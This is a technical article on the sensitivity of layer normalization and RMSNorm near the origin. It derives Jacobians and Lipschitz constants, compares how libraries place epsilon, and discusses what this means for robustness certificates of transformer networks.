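# Sensitivity of layer normalization and RMSNorm near the origin

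## Normalization layers and what a certificate asks of them

Layer normalization and RMSNorm rescale a vector inside a neural network so that its entries have a standard size. A large language model applies one or the other dozens of times to every piece of text it processes. Both divide the vector by a measure of its magnitude, which helps keep training stable. But when the vector is very small, the divisor is small too, so a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output. This may never matter in ordinary use, but it matters a good deal when proving how far a network's output can move when its input moves, because the proof has to cover very small vectors as well.

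These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pair of sublayers. The attention sublayer computes, for every token, a weighted sum of vectors from other positions in the text, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. The feed-forward sublayer works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Each sublayer adds its output to the token's vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Normalization also acts on one token's vector at a time. Most current models normalize the input to each sublayer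 (pre-norm), whereas the original transformer normalized the sum after the sublayer's output was added (post-norm).

### The two formulas

Take a vector x with d entries. Let μ be the mean of the entries and σ² their variance, the average of (xᵢ − μ)². Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to shorten training, has this form in present-day software:

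LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors that the network learns, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive constant that keeps the divisor away from zero. RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias. It uses the root mean square (RMS) of the vector, s = ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/√(s² + ε)

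Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed RMSNorm in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesizing that subtracting the mean contributes little to the success of layer normalization. In their experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

The two layers share their only nonlinear step, the normalization map φ(x) = x/√(s² + ε). RMSNorm is γ ⊙ φ(x), where γ is the gain. Layer normalization is γ ⊙ φ(Cx) + β, where β is the bias and C = I − (1/d)11ᵀ is the centering matrix, which subtracts the mean from every entry (1 is the vector of ones). Because centering is linear, it can often move elsewhere in the network. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, fold it into the upstream weight matrices by making each column sum to zero, after which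 the two layers produce identical outputs. The method also works across a residual sum, provided every branch has mean zero.

So an analysis of φ applies to both layers, but RMSNorm is sensitive near zero, while layer normalization is sensitive near any vector whose entries are almost equal, even if they are large. For example, centering turns (100, 100, 100, 100.004) into (−0.001, −0.001, −0.001, 0.003).

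For example, let x = (9, 3, 3, 1), with every gain at 1, every bias at 0 and ε = 0.00001. The squares 81, 9, 9 and 1 average 25, so s = 5, and RMSNorm returns (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2). Adding ε changes 25 to 25.00001, which makes no visible difference. Layer normalization first subtracts the mean, 4, which gives (5, −1, −1, −3), with variance 36/4 = 9. It then divides by 3 and returns (1.667, −0.333, −0.333, −1).

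Ba and colleagues show that rescaling a single input leaves the output of layer normalization unchanged, and Zhang and Sennrich show the same for RMSNorm, but both papers write their formulas without ε. With ε, dividing x by 1,000 changes both outputs. The scaled vector, (0.009, 0.003, 0.003, 0.001), has a mean square of 0.000025. Adding ε raises this to 0.000035, so the divisor is 0.00592 instead of 0.005. RMSNorm returns (1.521, 0.507, 0.507, 0.169), which is about 15% smaller than before. Layer normalization returns (1.147, −0.229, −0.229, −0.688), which is 31% smaller, because the variance, 0.000009, is now less than ε.

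The outputs for the small vector are slightly smaller, but they are much more sensitive to changes in the input. Adding 0.002 to the first entry of the original vector raises the first output of RMSNorm by about 0.00008. Adding the same amount to the first entry of the small vector raises it by 0.12, more than 1,500 times as much.

### Certificates and Lipschitz constants

A certificate is a proof, usually found by a computer, that a bound on a network's behaviour holds for every input in a stated set. Testing the network on a million inputs does not provide a certificate, because the network may behave differently on the next one. A typical certificate for an image classifier proves that changing a given picture by less than some radius does not change the label.

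Many certificates rest on a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard definition: a function f is K-Lipschitz if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that works. The link to certificates is short. If one class score leads another by m, and the difference between the scores has Lipschitz constant L, then no input change shorter than m/L can reverse their order. A certificate with a needlessly large L is still correct, but the radius it guarantees may be too small to be of any use.

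The constant is global if u and v range over all possible inputs, and local if they range over a stated set, such as a ball around one input. Some functions have a finite local constant but no finite global one. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. Luo and colleagues report that attention also has no finite global constant, and that the known local bounds grow with the size of the inputs. Normalization limits that size. The length of φ(x) is always less than √d, so an attention sublayer behind an RMSNorm receives only vectors from a ball of fixed radius, √d times the largest gain in absolute value. The tradeoff is that the normalization itself is steep near the origin.

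The layer's steepness near the origin depends on ε, and without ε it has no bound. When ε = 0, the outputs φ(x) and φ(−x) lie 2√d apart. As x shrinks towards zero, the outputs stay fixed while the distance between the inputs vanishes, so the ratio of output distance to input distance grows without bound. Exact invariance to rescaling, which the original papers present as an advantage, is therefore incompatible with a finite global Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues make the same point about layer normalization and mention a theoretical construction that uses it, in which the transformer subtracts two numbers and a layer with ε = 0 amplifies the tiny difference to +1 or −1.

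The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. If the first layer stretches a change by at most a factor of 3 and the second by at most a factor of 2, together they stretch it by at most a factor of 6. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its matrix. The constant of centering is 1, and that of the gain is the largest |γᵢ|. A normalization layer's constant is therefore at most the largest |γᵢ| times the constant of φ, so a steep φ multiplies the bound for the whole chain.

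The product is only an upper bound, and often a loose one. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product rule gives 4. Together, though, the two layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For a residual block x + f(x), the constant is at most 1 plus that of f, and a bound of this form never falls below 1. In a plain pre-norm model with 24 layers, and hence 48 residual blocks, the product rule would give 2⁴⁸, about 280 trillion, even if every sublayer, including its normalization, had a constant of just 1.

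### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

Multiplying constants discards all information about how the layers fit together. One way to keep some of it is to describe each component by quadratic constraints, which are quadratic inequalities that every input-output pair of the component satisfies. For example, if two inputs to the function max(0, x) differ by a, their outputs differ by some b between 0 and a, or equivalently b(a − b) ≥ 0. This constraint is called incremental because it relates the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs. The inequality replaces the function in the rest of the proof.

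Suppose that the whole network is y = 2·max(0, x) and that the aim is to prove a Lipschitz constant of at most L, which means 4b² ≤ L²a². It is enough to find a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for which

L²a² − 4b² − λb(a − b) ≥ 0 for all numbers a and b.

With L = 2 and λ = 8, the expression L²a² − 4b² − λb(a − b) equals 4(a − b)², which is never negative. For any pair (a, b) that the network can produce, λb(a − b) is at least zero, so L²a² − 4b² is also at least zero, which completes the proof.

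In a real network, a and b are long vectors, and every nonlinear component contributes inequalities with their own multipliers. The left side is then a large quadratic expression in all the differences, which is never negative exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on L² and on the multipliers, so minimizing L² under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. Reliable solvers exist for such problems, and they find the best L² and the multipliers together. The resulting bound covers every function that satisfies the inequalities. If the inequalities describe φ loosely, they also allow functions far steeper than φ, and the resulting L is correspondingly large.

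### Where epsilon enters and how large it is

Any bound that covers small vectors depends on ε, and software libraries differ in both its value and its place in the formula. The most common convention adds ε inside the square root, as in the definition of φ above. PyTorch's *LayerNorm* page and Keras' *LayerNormalization layer* page both give this formula. PyTorch's text also describes ε as a value "added to the denominator", which would better describe adding ε outside the square root, so the formula is more reliable than the text.

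That other convention divides by σ + ε, with ε outside the root. AllenNLP, a library for language processing, does this for layer normalization, and Kunpeng's *RMSNorm* likewise divides by s + ε. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) also describes adding the constant to σ. A third option is to take a maximum, as PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.normalize* does. It computes x/max(‖x‖, ε), which gives every vector longer than ε a length of exactly 1 and multiplies every shorter one by 1/ε. There are also hybrids, such as a helper function in Flax, a neural-network library, that puts ε inside the root but adds it to the sum of the squares, which is the same as adding ε/d to their mean.

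The same value of ε therefore has a different effect inside the root than outside it. Inside the root, ε is added to a squared quantity, so a value of 10⁻⁶ starts to matter once the RMS falls to around √ε = 0.001. Outside the root, the same value has no comparable effect until the RMS is near 0.000001. For the small vector in the worked example, layer normalization shrinks the output by 5% with 10⁻⁶ inside the root and by 0.03% with 10⁻⁶ outside. The placement also changes the steepest slope of the division, which is 1/√ε with ε inside the root and 1/ε with ε outside.

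Default values include 10⁻³ in Keras, 10⁻⁵ in PyTorch's layer normalization and 10⁻⁶ in Flax. If the user sets no value, PyTorch's *RMSNorm* uses the machine epsilon of the type in which it computes, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the type can hold. For both 16-bit and 32-bit inputs, this is the 32-bit value, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. An older page of the PyTorch documentation instead gave the machine epsilon of the input's own type. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, that would be 0.0078, about 65,000 times as large, and a certificate that assumed one value would not be valid for the other. Other RMSNorm defaults are 10⁻⁵ on fairseq2's *Normalization Layers* page and 10⁻⁶ in MaxText and the torchtune module in PyTorch's *rms norm* source code.

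Developers can override the default, so the value for a trained model is the one in its configuration file. For DeepSeek V4, an open-weight family from 2026, the value is 10⁻⁶ in NVIDIA's configuration class and in copies of the Hugging Face configuration files for the Pro and Flash versions. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), it is 10⁻⁵ in OneThingAI's mirror of the configuration file.

| Layer or model | ε | Place of ε | Input size at which ε equals the term it joins |
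|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, layer normalization | 10⁻³ | inside the root | σ ≈ 0.032 |
| PyTorch, layer normalization | 10⁻⁵ | inside the root | σ ≈ 0.0032 |
| Flax, layer normalization | 10⁻⁶ | inside the root | σ = 0.001 |
| PyTorch, RMSNorm, 16-bit and 32-bit inputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | inside the root | s ≈ 0.00035 |
| AllenNLP, layer normalization | 10⁻⁶ | outside the root | σ = 0.000001 |
| PyTorch, normalize function | 10⁻¹² | maximum with the norm | ‖x‖ = 10⁻¹² |
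| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Flash, RMSNorm | 10⁻⁶ | depends on the model code | s = 0.001 if inside the root |
| gpt-oss-20b, RMSNorm | 10⁻⁵ | depends on the model code | s ≈ 0.0032 if inside the root |

The configuration entry `rms_norm_eps` contains only a number, so anyone writing a certificate for one of these models has to take the formula from the code that runs the model.

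## How sensitive the division is at each distance from the origin

In the example above, adding 0.002 to one entry of a small vector moved the output by 0.12. The Jacobian of φ gives the effect of any small change to any vector. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes, and the matrix has a simple exact form.

### The Jacobian and its two eigenvalues

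Write r = √(s² + ε) for the divisor, so that φ(x) = x/r. Since s² is the average of the squared entries, the derivative of r² with respect to xⱼ is 2xⱼ/d, and the derivative of r itself is xⱼ/(dr). By the quotient rule,

∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(dr³),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first term is the effect of changing the numerator. The second arises because a change to any entry also changes the divisor. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) contains the same formula, followed by a bound of 2/ε on the square of each entry, which is twice as large as it needs to be. In matrix form, with I for the identity matrix,

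J(x) = (1/r)(I − xxᵀ/(dr²)).

Now apply J to a small change v. If v is perpendicular to x, then xᵀv = 0, the second term vanishes and Jv = v/r. For a change along x, take v = x. Since xᵀx = ds²,

Jx = (1/r)(1 − s²/r²)x = (ε/r³)x,

because r² − s² = ε. Every change is the sum of a part across x and a part along x, so these two factors describe J completely. They are its eigenvalues:

across x (d − 1 directions): 1/√(s² + ε)

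along x (one direction): ε/(s² + ε)^(3/2)

The factor along x equals the factor across x multiplied by ε/(s² + ε). A change along x affects only the vector's length, which the division removes, though not completely when ε > 0. A change across x turns the vector, and the division preserves direction. When ε = 0, the factor along x is zero. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) derives this case and describes RMSNorm as a "radial filter", which absorbs changes along the vector and passes on changes across it.

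With ε = 10⁻⁵, PyTorch's default for layer normalization, the two factors are as follows.

| RMS of the input, s | Factor across x | Factor along x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 302 | 274 |
| 0.01 | 95.3 | 8.67 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.00999 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0000100 |

The behavior changes around s = √ε, which is 0.0032 here. Well above that value, the factor across x is close to 1/s, while the factor along x is close to ε/s³ and falls much faster as s grows. Well below it, both factors are close to 1/√ε, so the direction of the change no longer matters. φ therefore does almost no normalizing near the origin and instead multiplies every vector there by about 316.

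For the earlier example vector x = (9, 3, 3, 1), which has s = 5, the sensitivity factors are 0.2 across x and 0.00000008 along x. Dividing the vector by 1,000 raises them to 169 and 48. That is an increase of 845 times across x and about 600 million times along x, where the sensitivity had been negligible.

The factor across x also drops below 1 once s² + ε exceeds 1, so the division damps changes to large vectors. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) bases a theory of generalization on this damping. If the variance entering every layer is large, each normalization shrinks the bound on the whole network, and the reduction is exponential in the number of normalization layers. The opposite happens when the variance is small.

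The layer acts on each token's vector separately, so the Jacobian for a whole text is block diagonal, with one block per token. Emadi (2026) notes this for layer normalization in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*. The norm of a block diagonal matrix is the largest norm among its blocks, so a single token near the origin is enough to give the layer a large local constant.

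### The global constant and the place of epsilon

J is symmetric, so it stretches no change by more than its larger eigenvalue, 1/√(s² + ε). This is at most 1/√ε for every x. Adding up the effect of J along the straight line from y to x then gives

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖/√ε

for all inputs. No smaller constant works, because at the origin J = I/√ε. The global Lipschitz constant of φ is therefore exactly 1/√ε, which is 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

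With a gain, the constant is at most max|γᵢ|/√ε. RMSNorm attains this value at the origin, where its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with entries γᵢ/√ε. In *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, Pethick (2026) gives the constant as g/√ε for a single gain g shared by all coordinates, and notes that the layer never increases distances if g ≤ √ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, this requires a gain of at most 0.0032. A gain of 1 would need ε = 1, which is large enough to affect ordinary vectors. For example, an input with RMS 1 would come out with RMS 0.71.

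These results assume that ε is added to the mean of the squares, inside the square root. Other conventions give different constants. If the layer computes x/(s + ε), the same calculation gives a factor of 1/(s + ε) across x and ε/(s + ε)² along x, and both equal 1/ε at the origin. Qi, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant*, keep ε inside the root but add it to the sum of the squares, and get a constant of √d/√ε for a gain of 1. The last column of the table assumes vectors of 4,096 entries.

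| Division | Factor across x | Factor along x | Largest value | Largest value for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/√(s² + ε) | 1/√(s² + ε) | ε/(s² + ε)^(3/2) | 1/√ε | 1,000 |
| √d·x/√(‖x‖² + ε) | √d/√(‖x‖² + ε) | √d·ε/(‖x‖² + ε)^(3/2) | √d/√ε | 64,000 |
| x/(s + ε) | 1/(s + ε) | ε/(s + ε)² | 1/ε | 1,000,000 |
| x/max(‖x‖, ε) | 1/max(‖x‖, ε) | 1/ε if ‖x‖ < ε, 0 if ‖x‖ > ε | 1/ε | 1,000,000 |

For an input with RMS 1, the first three rows agree to within one part in a million. (The last row scales its output to length 1 instead of √d, so its factor there is 1/64.) Near zero they differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Making ε 100 times smaller multiplies the constant by 10 if ε is inside the root and by 100 if it is outside.

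So it is only roughly right to say that the worst case grows as "inverse epsilon". A certificate that uses 1/ε for a layer with ε inside the root is still valid when ε is below 1, but its constant is larger than necessary, by a factor of 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵. If the layer has ε outside the root and the certificate uses 1/√ε, the constant is too small and the conclusion may be false.

### Two inputs a finite distance apart

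The Jacobian approximates the effect of a very small change v to the input x. For ε = 0, *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* gives the error of this linear approximation as of order √d‖v‖²/‖x‖², so the approximation is good only while v is short compared with x. For example, the vector (0.009, 0.003, 0.003, 0.001) has length 0.01. For RMSNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵, the Jacobian predicts that adding 0.002 to its first entry raises the first output by 0.142, but the actual increase is 0.119.

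A certificate has to cover pairs of inputs that may be much further apart. Bounding the slope along the line between them, as in the proof of the global constant, gives a valid bound, but it can be very loose. Suppose x has RMS 0.1, y = −x and ε = 10⁻⁵. The line from y to x passes through the origin, where the slope is 316. Yet the outputs are only 10 times as far apart as the inputs, because the slope along x is large for only a short stretch of the line. Excluding small vectors from the input set does not solve the problem, because a line between two vectors with RMS of at least 0.1 can still pass through the excluded region.

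A better bound uses only the lengths of the two inputs. Begin with the case ε = 0, in which the division keeps the direction of a vector and discards its length. Let x = au and y = bv, where u and v are unit vectors and a and b are the lengths. Expanding the inner product gives

⟨u − v, au − bv⟩ = a − b⟨u, v⟩ − a⟨u, v⟩ + b = (a + b)(1 − ⟨u, v⟩).

Since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩, this is

⟨u − v, au − bv⟩ = ½(a + b)‖u − v‖².

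By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is at most ‖u − v‖ times ‖au − bv‖. Dividing both sides by ‖u − v‖ and by ½(a + b) leaves

‖u − v‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖/(‖x‖ + ‖y‖).

This is the Dunkl–Williams inequality (1964) for the Euclidean norm. The distance between two vectors' directions is at most the distance between the vectors divided by their average length. According to Mercer (2007), in *The Dunkl–Williams Inequality in an Inner Product Space*, equality holds only if the vectors have the same length or point in opposite directions. Both conditions hold in the example with y = −x.

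Dividing ‖x − y‖ by the longer of the two lengths, instead of their average, does not always give an upper bound on the distance between the directions. Mercer's counterexample is x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 2), whose directions are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Dividing ‖x − y‖ = √5 by the longer length gives 1.12, which is too small. Dividing by the average length gives 1.49, a valid and fairly tight bound, and dividing by the shorter length gives a weaker bound of 2.24. If we know only that both vectors have length at least m, we are left with the weaker bound, with constant 1/m, which *ModHiFi* (2025) proves directly from two points.

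The inequality is loose for vectors that differ mainly in length. If y = 2x, the directions are identical, yet the bound is 2/3. Mercer proves a refinement, which gives 2/9 in this case. His proof also uses an exact formula from the law of cosines,

‖u − v‖² = (‖x − y‖² − (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)²)/(‖x‖‖y‖),

which gives zero, as it should. The subtracted term is the part of the change that only alters length. The Dunkl–Williams inequality ignores it, so it cannot show how little a change along x matters.

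The constant 2 also depends on measuring distance by the Euclidean norm. For a general norm, the constant is 4. Mathprof (2013), in *Dunkl-Williams inequality*, shows that no smaller constant works for every norm, using the vectors (1, η) and (1, 0), with η very small, and the sum of absolute values as the norm. The entry also cites a 1964 result of Kirk and Smiley that if the inequality holds with the constant 2 for every pair of vectors, the norm must come from an inner product, as the Euclidean norm does.

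The same thing happens for radial projection onto the unit ball, which leaves vectors of length at most 1 unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length 1. PyTorch's x/max(‖x‖, ε) is this projection applied to x/ε. With Euclidean distance, the projection's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the largest value in the last row of the table is exactly 1/ε. Thele (1974), in *Some results on the radial projection in Banach spaces*, proved that the constant is less than 2 exactly when the space is "uniformly nonsquare". This condition excludes norms whose unit ball looks like a square in some plane, such as the largest absolute entry. Anyone who certifies a network against changes of a fixed size in every entry therefore cannot simply reuse the Euclidean constants.

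### Epsilon as an extra coordinate

With ε > 0, the output φ(x) is always shorter than √d, so φ does not project onto a sphere and the Dunkl–Williams inequality does not apply directly. Appending one constant coordinate to the input gets around this. Let

x̃ = (x, √(dε)),

a vector with d + 1 entries. Its length is √(ds² + dε) = r√d, so rescaling it to length √d means dividing it by r. The result is

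(x/r, √(dε)/r) = (φ(x), √(dε)/r).

The first d entries are exactly φ(x). So φ amounts to three steps: append the constant, project onto a sphere of radius √d in d + 1 dimensions, and drop the last coordinate. Appending the same constant to both inputs leaves the distance between them unchanged. The projection obeys the Dunkl–Williams inequality. Dropping a coordinate never increases a distance. Putting these together, with sₓ and s_y for the RMS of the two inputs,

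‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖/(√(sₓ² + ε) + √(s_y² + ε)).

Both square roots are at least √ε, so the global constant 1/√ε follows again, this time without calculus. The new bound is often far smaller than this constant. For example, if x has RMS 1, y is the zero vector and ε = 10⁻⁵, the new bound limits the growth in distance to a factor of 1.99, compared with 316 for the global constant. The true factor is 1.00. The new bound is exact when the two inputs have the same RMS.

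Since x̃ contains the fixed entry √(dε), its length divided by √d is at least √ε, even when x is zero. Epsilon therefore acts like a small extra component in a direction that the network does not use. If s is also guaranteed to be at least m, the constant improves to 1/√(m² + ε). This helps much only if m is well above √ε, since at m = √ε the improvement is a factor of 1.41.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization*, also append a constant to the vector before normalizing, but they do so to study whether a network with RMSNorm can imitate one without it. Their constant M is large, so the length of the extended vector hardly depends on the original entries, and the division multiplies all inputs from a bounded set by almost the same number. After rescaling, the remaining distortion is a factor of (1 + ‖x‖²/M²)^(−1/2), and the error shrinks in proportion to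 1/M². Their formula has no ε, but setting M = √(dε) gives the present case, where the distortion is (1 + s²/ε)^(−1/2). This confirms that φ is nearly linear when s is much smaller than √ε. When s is a tenth of √ε, the output is only 0.5% shorter than x/√ε.

The extra coordinate also gives the two eigenvalues a geometric meaning. The inputs lie on a flat sheet at height √(dε) above the center of the sphere. With 4,096 entries and ε = 10⁻⁵, the height is 0.2 and the radius of the sphere is 64. The map moves each input along its ray from the center until it meets the sphere. The zero vector goes to the north pole, and larger inputs land closer to the equator. The map greatly stretches the patch of the sheet within about 0.2 of the zero vector, because that patch has to cover the whole cap from the pole down to 45 degrees.

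Let θ be the angle between the ray and the vertical, so cos θ = √ε/r. A small step perpendicular to x is multiplied by 1/r. A small step along x is multiplied by 1/r and by two factors of cos θ, one because the step meets the ray at a slant, and one because dropping the last coordinate flattens the tilted surface of the sphere. The product is cos²θ/r = ε/r³, the smaller eigenvalue.

### Layer normalization near vectors with equal entries

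Layer normalization applies φ to the centered vector Cx, whose RMS is the standard deviation σ. By the chain rule, its Jacobian is

diag(γ) · J(Cx) · C,

where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains. Than and Emadi both derive this matrix, Than without the gain. Leaving the gain aside, it treats three kinds of change differently. Adding the same number to every entry has no effect, because C removes it. A change along Cx has the factor ε/(σ² + ε)^(3/2). Any change perpendicular to both has the factor 1/√(σ² + ε). These are the eigenvalues from before with σ in place of s, plus one eigenvalue of zero.

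For layer normalization, the factors are largest when σ = 0, which happens whenever all the entries of x are equal. These vectors form a line through the origin, and the layer is as sensitive at every point on this line as it is at the origin. The region of high sensitivity is therefore an infinitely long cylinder around the line, whereas for RMSNorm it is a ball of the same radius.

With ε = 10⁻⁵, all gains 1 and all biases 0, layer normalization maps (100, 100, 100, 100) to zeros. Raising the last entry by 0.004 changes the output to (−0.277, −0.277, −0.277, 0.832), so the output moves 240 times as far as the input. With the same settings, RMSNorm maps the original vector to four ones, and the same change moves each output entry by at most about 0.00003.

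Ni and colleagues omit ε, so they have to define the output separately for vectors with zero variance, and they set it to zero. Layer normalization is then discontinuous at every point on the line formed by these vectors. With ε, the formula gives zero on this line before the bias is added, and the output changes steeply but continuously near it.

Emadi proves that the global constant of layer normalization is at most max|γᵢ|/√ε, as for RMSNorm. Centering lowers it only slightly. A unit change to the coordinate with the largest gain has length √(1 − 1/d) after centering. Following a small step in this centered direction through the layer, starting from a vector with equal entries, shows that the constant is at least √(1 − 1/d) times the upper bound. For vectors of 4,096 entries, the lower and upper bounds differ by about 0.01%.

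The mean square of a vector is s² = μ² + σ², so σ is never larger than s. A floor on σ is therefore also a floor on s, but a floor on s does not keep σ above zero. For example, the vector (100, 100, 100, 100) has RMS 100 and standard deviation 0. A norm floor for layer normalization must therefore apply to σ. Guo and colleagues fold the centering into the upstream weights, which reduces the line of vectors with equal entries to the origin, the only point on it with mean zero. This does not make the network less sensitive, because the activations that used to lie near the line now lie near the origin.

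## First view: accept the worst case set by epsilon

A proof can handle the steep region around the origin by assuming that any input might fall there. Each normalization layer then contributes its global constant, max|γᵢ|/√ε, regardless of the actual input. With gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this constant is about 316.

The main advantage of this bound is that it holds for any input, including ordinary text, random characters and text that an attacker has written to push activations towards zero. A bound based on measured activations covers only inputs similar to those used for the measurements, and an attacker has good reason to look for others.

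The approach also leaves the trained model unchanged. Computing the constant requires the value of ε, the largest gain, and the place where ε enters the formula, which can be found in the code. Retraining the attention weights upstream may send very different vectors to the layer, but the constant stays the same unless the gain or ε changes. Without further information, no proof can give a noticeably smaller constant, because the layer nearly attains this one near the origin.

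### Why the published constants differ

For vectors of 4,096 entries and ε = 10⁻⁵, published global constants range from 316 to about 1.3 million. They differ partly because they apply to different layers and use different measures of distance, and partly because some proofs give looser bounds than necessary.

Emadi gives max|γᵢ|/√ε, the value derived above for Euclidean distance. Qi and colleagues also use Euclidean distance, and their constant is √d times as large only because their layer adds ε to the sum of the squares instead of the mean. Each constant is right for its own layer, but applying the larger one to PyTorch's layer with 4,096 entries would overstate the sensitivity by a factor of 64.

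*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) uses a different formula. Its layer divides the centered vector by the sum of its length and a constant |γ₂|, with no square root around the sum, and multiplies the result by a number γ₁. Nagler first proves a Lipschitz constant of 2|γ₁|/|γ₂| for vectors with mean zero. The factor of 2 arises because the proof separately bounds the effects of changing the numerator and the divisor, then adds the bounds. For other vectors, the proof doubles the Lipschitz constant to 4|γ₁|/|γ₂| to allow for the possibility that centering doubles the distance between two vectors.

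Neither doubling is necessary. Centering has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and dividing by ‖x‖ + |γ₂| has a constant of 1/|γ₂|, as in the earlier case with ε outside the root. The exact constant is therefore |γ₁|/|γ₂|, a quarter of the published one.

The largest published values come from Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, and from Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*. Both analyze layer normalization with ε in the usual place, but they measure a vector by its largest absolute entry, known as the maximum norm or ∞-norm. Kim and colleagues obtain

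max|γᵢ| · (d² − 2)/(d√ε),

and describe the bound as loose. Ye and colleagues follow the same steps and round (d² − 2)/d = d − 2/d up to d. The two results are practically identical, and both grow in proportion to the width of the vector.

### Checking a conjecture in the maximum-norm proof

Much of that growth comes from a single step. In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest row sum, with every entry taken as an absolute value. Kim and colleagues split the Jacobian of layer normalization into the part due to centering and the part due to the changing divisor. In units of max|γᵢ|/√ε, the centering part contributes at most 2(d − 1)/d. To bound the other part, let z be the centered input, rescaled so that its largest absolute entry is 1. The contribution is then at most the ratio

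ρ = (sum of |zᵢ|)/(sum of zᵢ²).

They show that ρ is at most d − 2, a step they call crude, and adding the two contributions gives a bound of d − 2/d. The vector with one entry equal to 1 and all the others equal to −1/(d − 1) gives ρ = 2(d − 1)/d, which they conjecture is the maximum. If so, the whole bound would stay below 4 for every width.

The conjecture fails for d = 16, where the conjectured maximum is 1.875. A vector with one entry of 1, ten entries of −0.2 and five entries of 0.2 is centered, because its entries add up to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Their absolute values add up to 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 and their squares to 1 + 15 × 0.04 = 1.6, so the ratio is 4/1.6 = 2.5.

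No centered vector with 16 entries does better. To see this for any width, let S be the sum of the absolute values of the other d − 1 entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares add up to at least S²/(d − 1), so

ρ ≤ (1 + S)/(1 + S²/(d − 1)).

Setting the derivative of the right side to zero gives S² + 2S = d − 1, and hence S = √d − 1. Substituting this value gives

ρ ≤ (√d + 1)/2.

Equality requires each of the other entries to be 1/(√d + 1) or its negative. For the mean to be zero, (d + √d)/2 of them must be negative and (d − √d)/2 − 1 positive. These counts are whole numbers whenever d is a perfect square, so the ceiling is exact for those widths and still a valid upper bound for others. The small entries of the conjectured vector all have the same sign. Mixing the signs allows a larger sum of absolute values while keeping the mean at zero.

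At d = 16, replacing d − 2 = 14 with 2.5 cuts the bound from 15.875 to 1.875 + 2.5 = 4.375, in units of max|γᵢ|/√ε. At d = 4,096, the ceiling on ρ is 32.5, and the bound falls from about 4,096 to 34.5. The published bound remains correct because its proof does not use the conjecture.

Even 34.5 is too large, because the proof lets two incompatible things happen at once. It takes the factor 1/√(σ² + ε) at its largest, where σ = 0, but it bounds the contribution of the changing divisor as if ε were negligible beside σ². Write t = σ²/(σ² + ε), which runs from 0 at σ = 0 towards 1 for large σ. Keeping the two factors together gives at most

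√(1 − t) · (2(d − 1)/d + t(√d + 1)/2).

For d = 4,096, this expression peaks at 13.7, near t = 0.65. When the extremal vector's large entry is at the coordinate with the largest gain and makes t about 0.66, the corresponding row of the Jacobian has an absolute sum of 12.7. So the true maximum-norm constant lies between 12.7 and 13.7 times max|γᵢ|/√ε. It grows roughly as √d, so a bound of 4 cannot hold for all widths.

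### The choice of norm

These figures describe the same layer as the Euclidean constant of 1 unit, but they measure the size of a change differently. A change of 0.01 in every one of 4,096 entries has size 0.01 in the maximum norm and 0.64 in the Euclidean norm. The maximum norm is therefore the right one for a certificate against small changes to every entry, and the Euclidean norm for one that limits the total size of a change.

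A vector's Euclidean length is at least its largest absolute entry and at most √d times that value, so a Euclidean constant of K implies a maximum-norm constant of at most √d·K. For 4,096 entries, this conversion gives 64 units, far below the published 4,096. At d = 16 it gives 4, which is tighter than the corrected bound of 4.375 but looser than the 2.23 that comes from keeping the two factors together.

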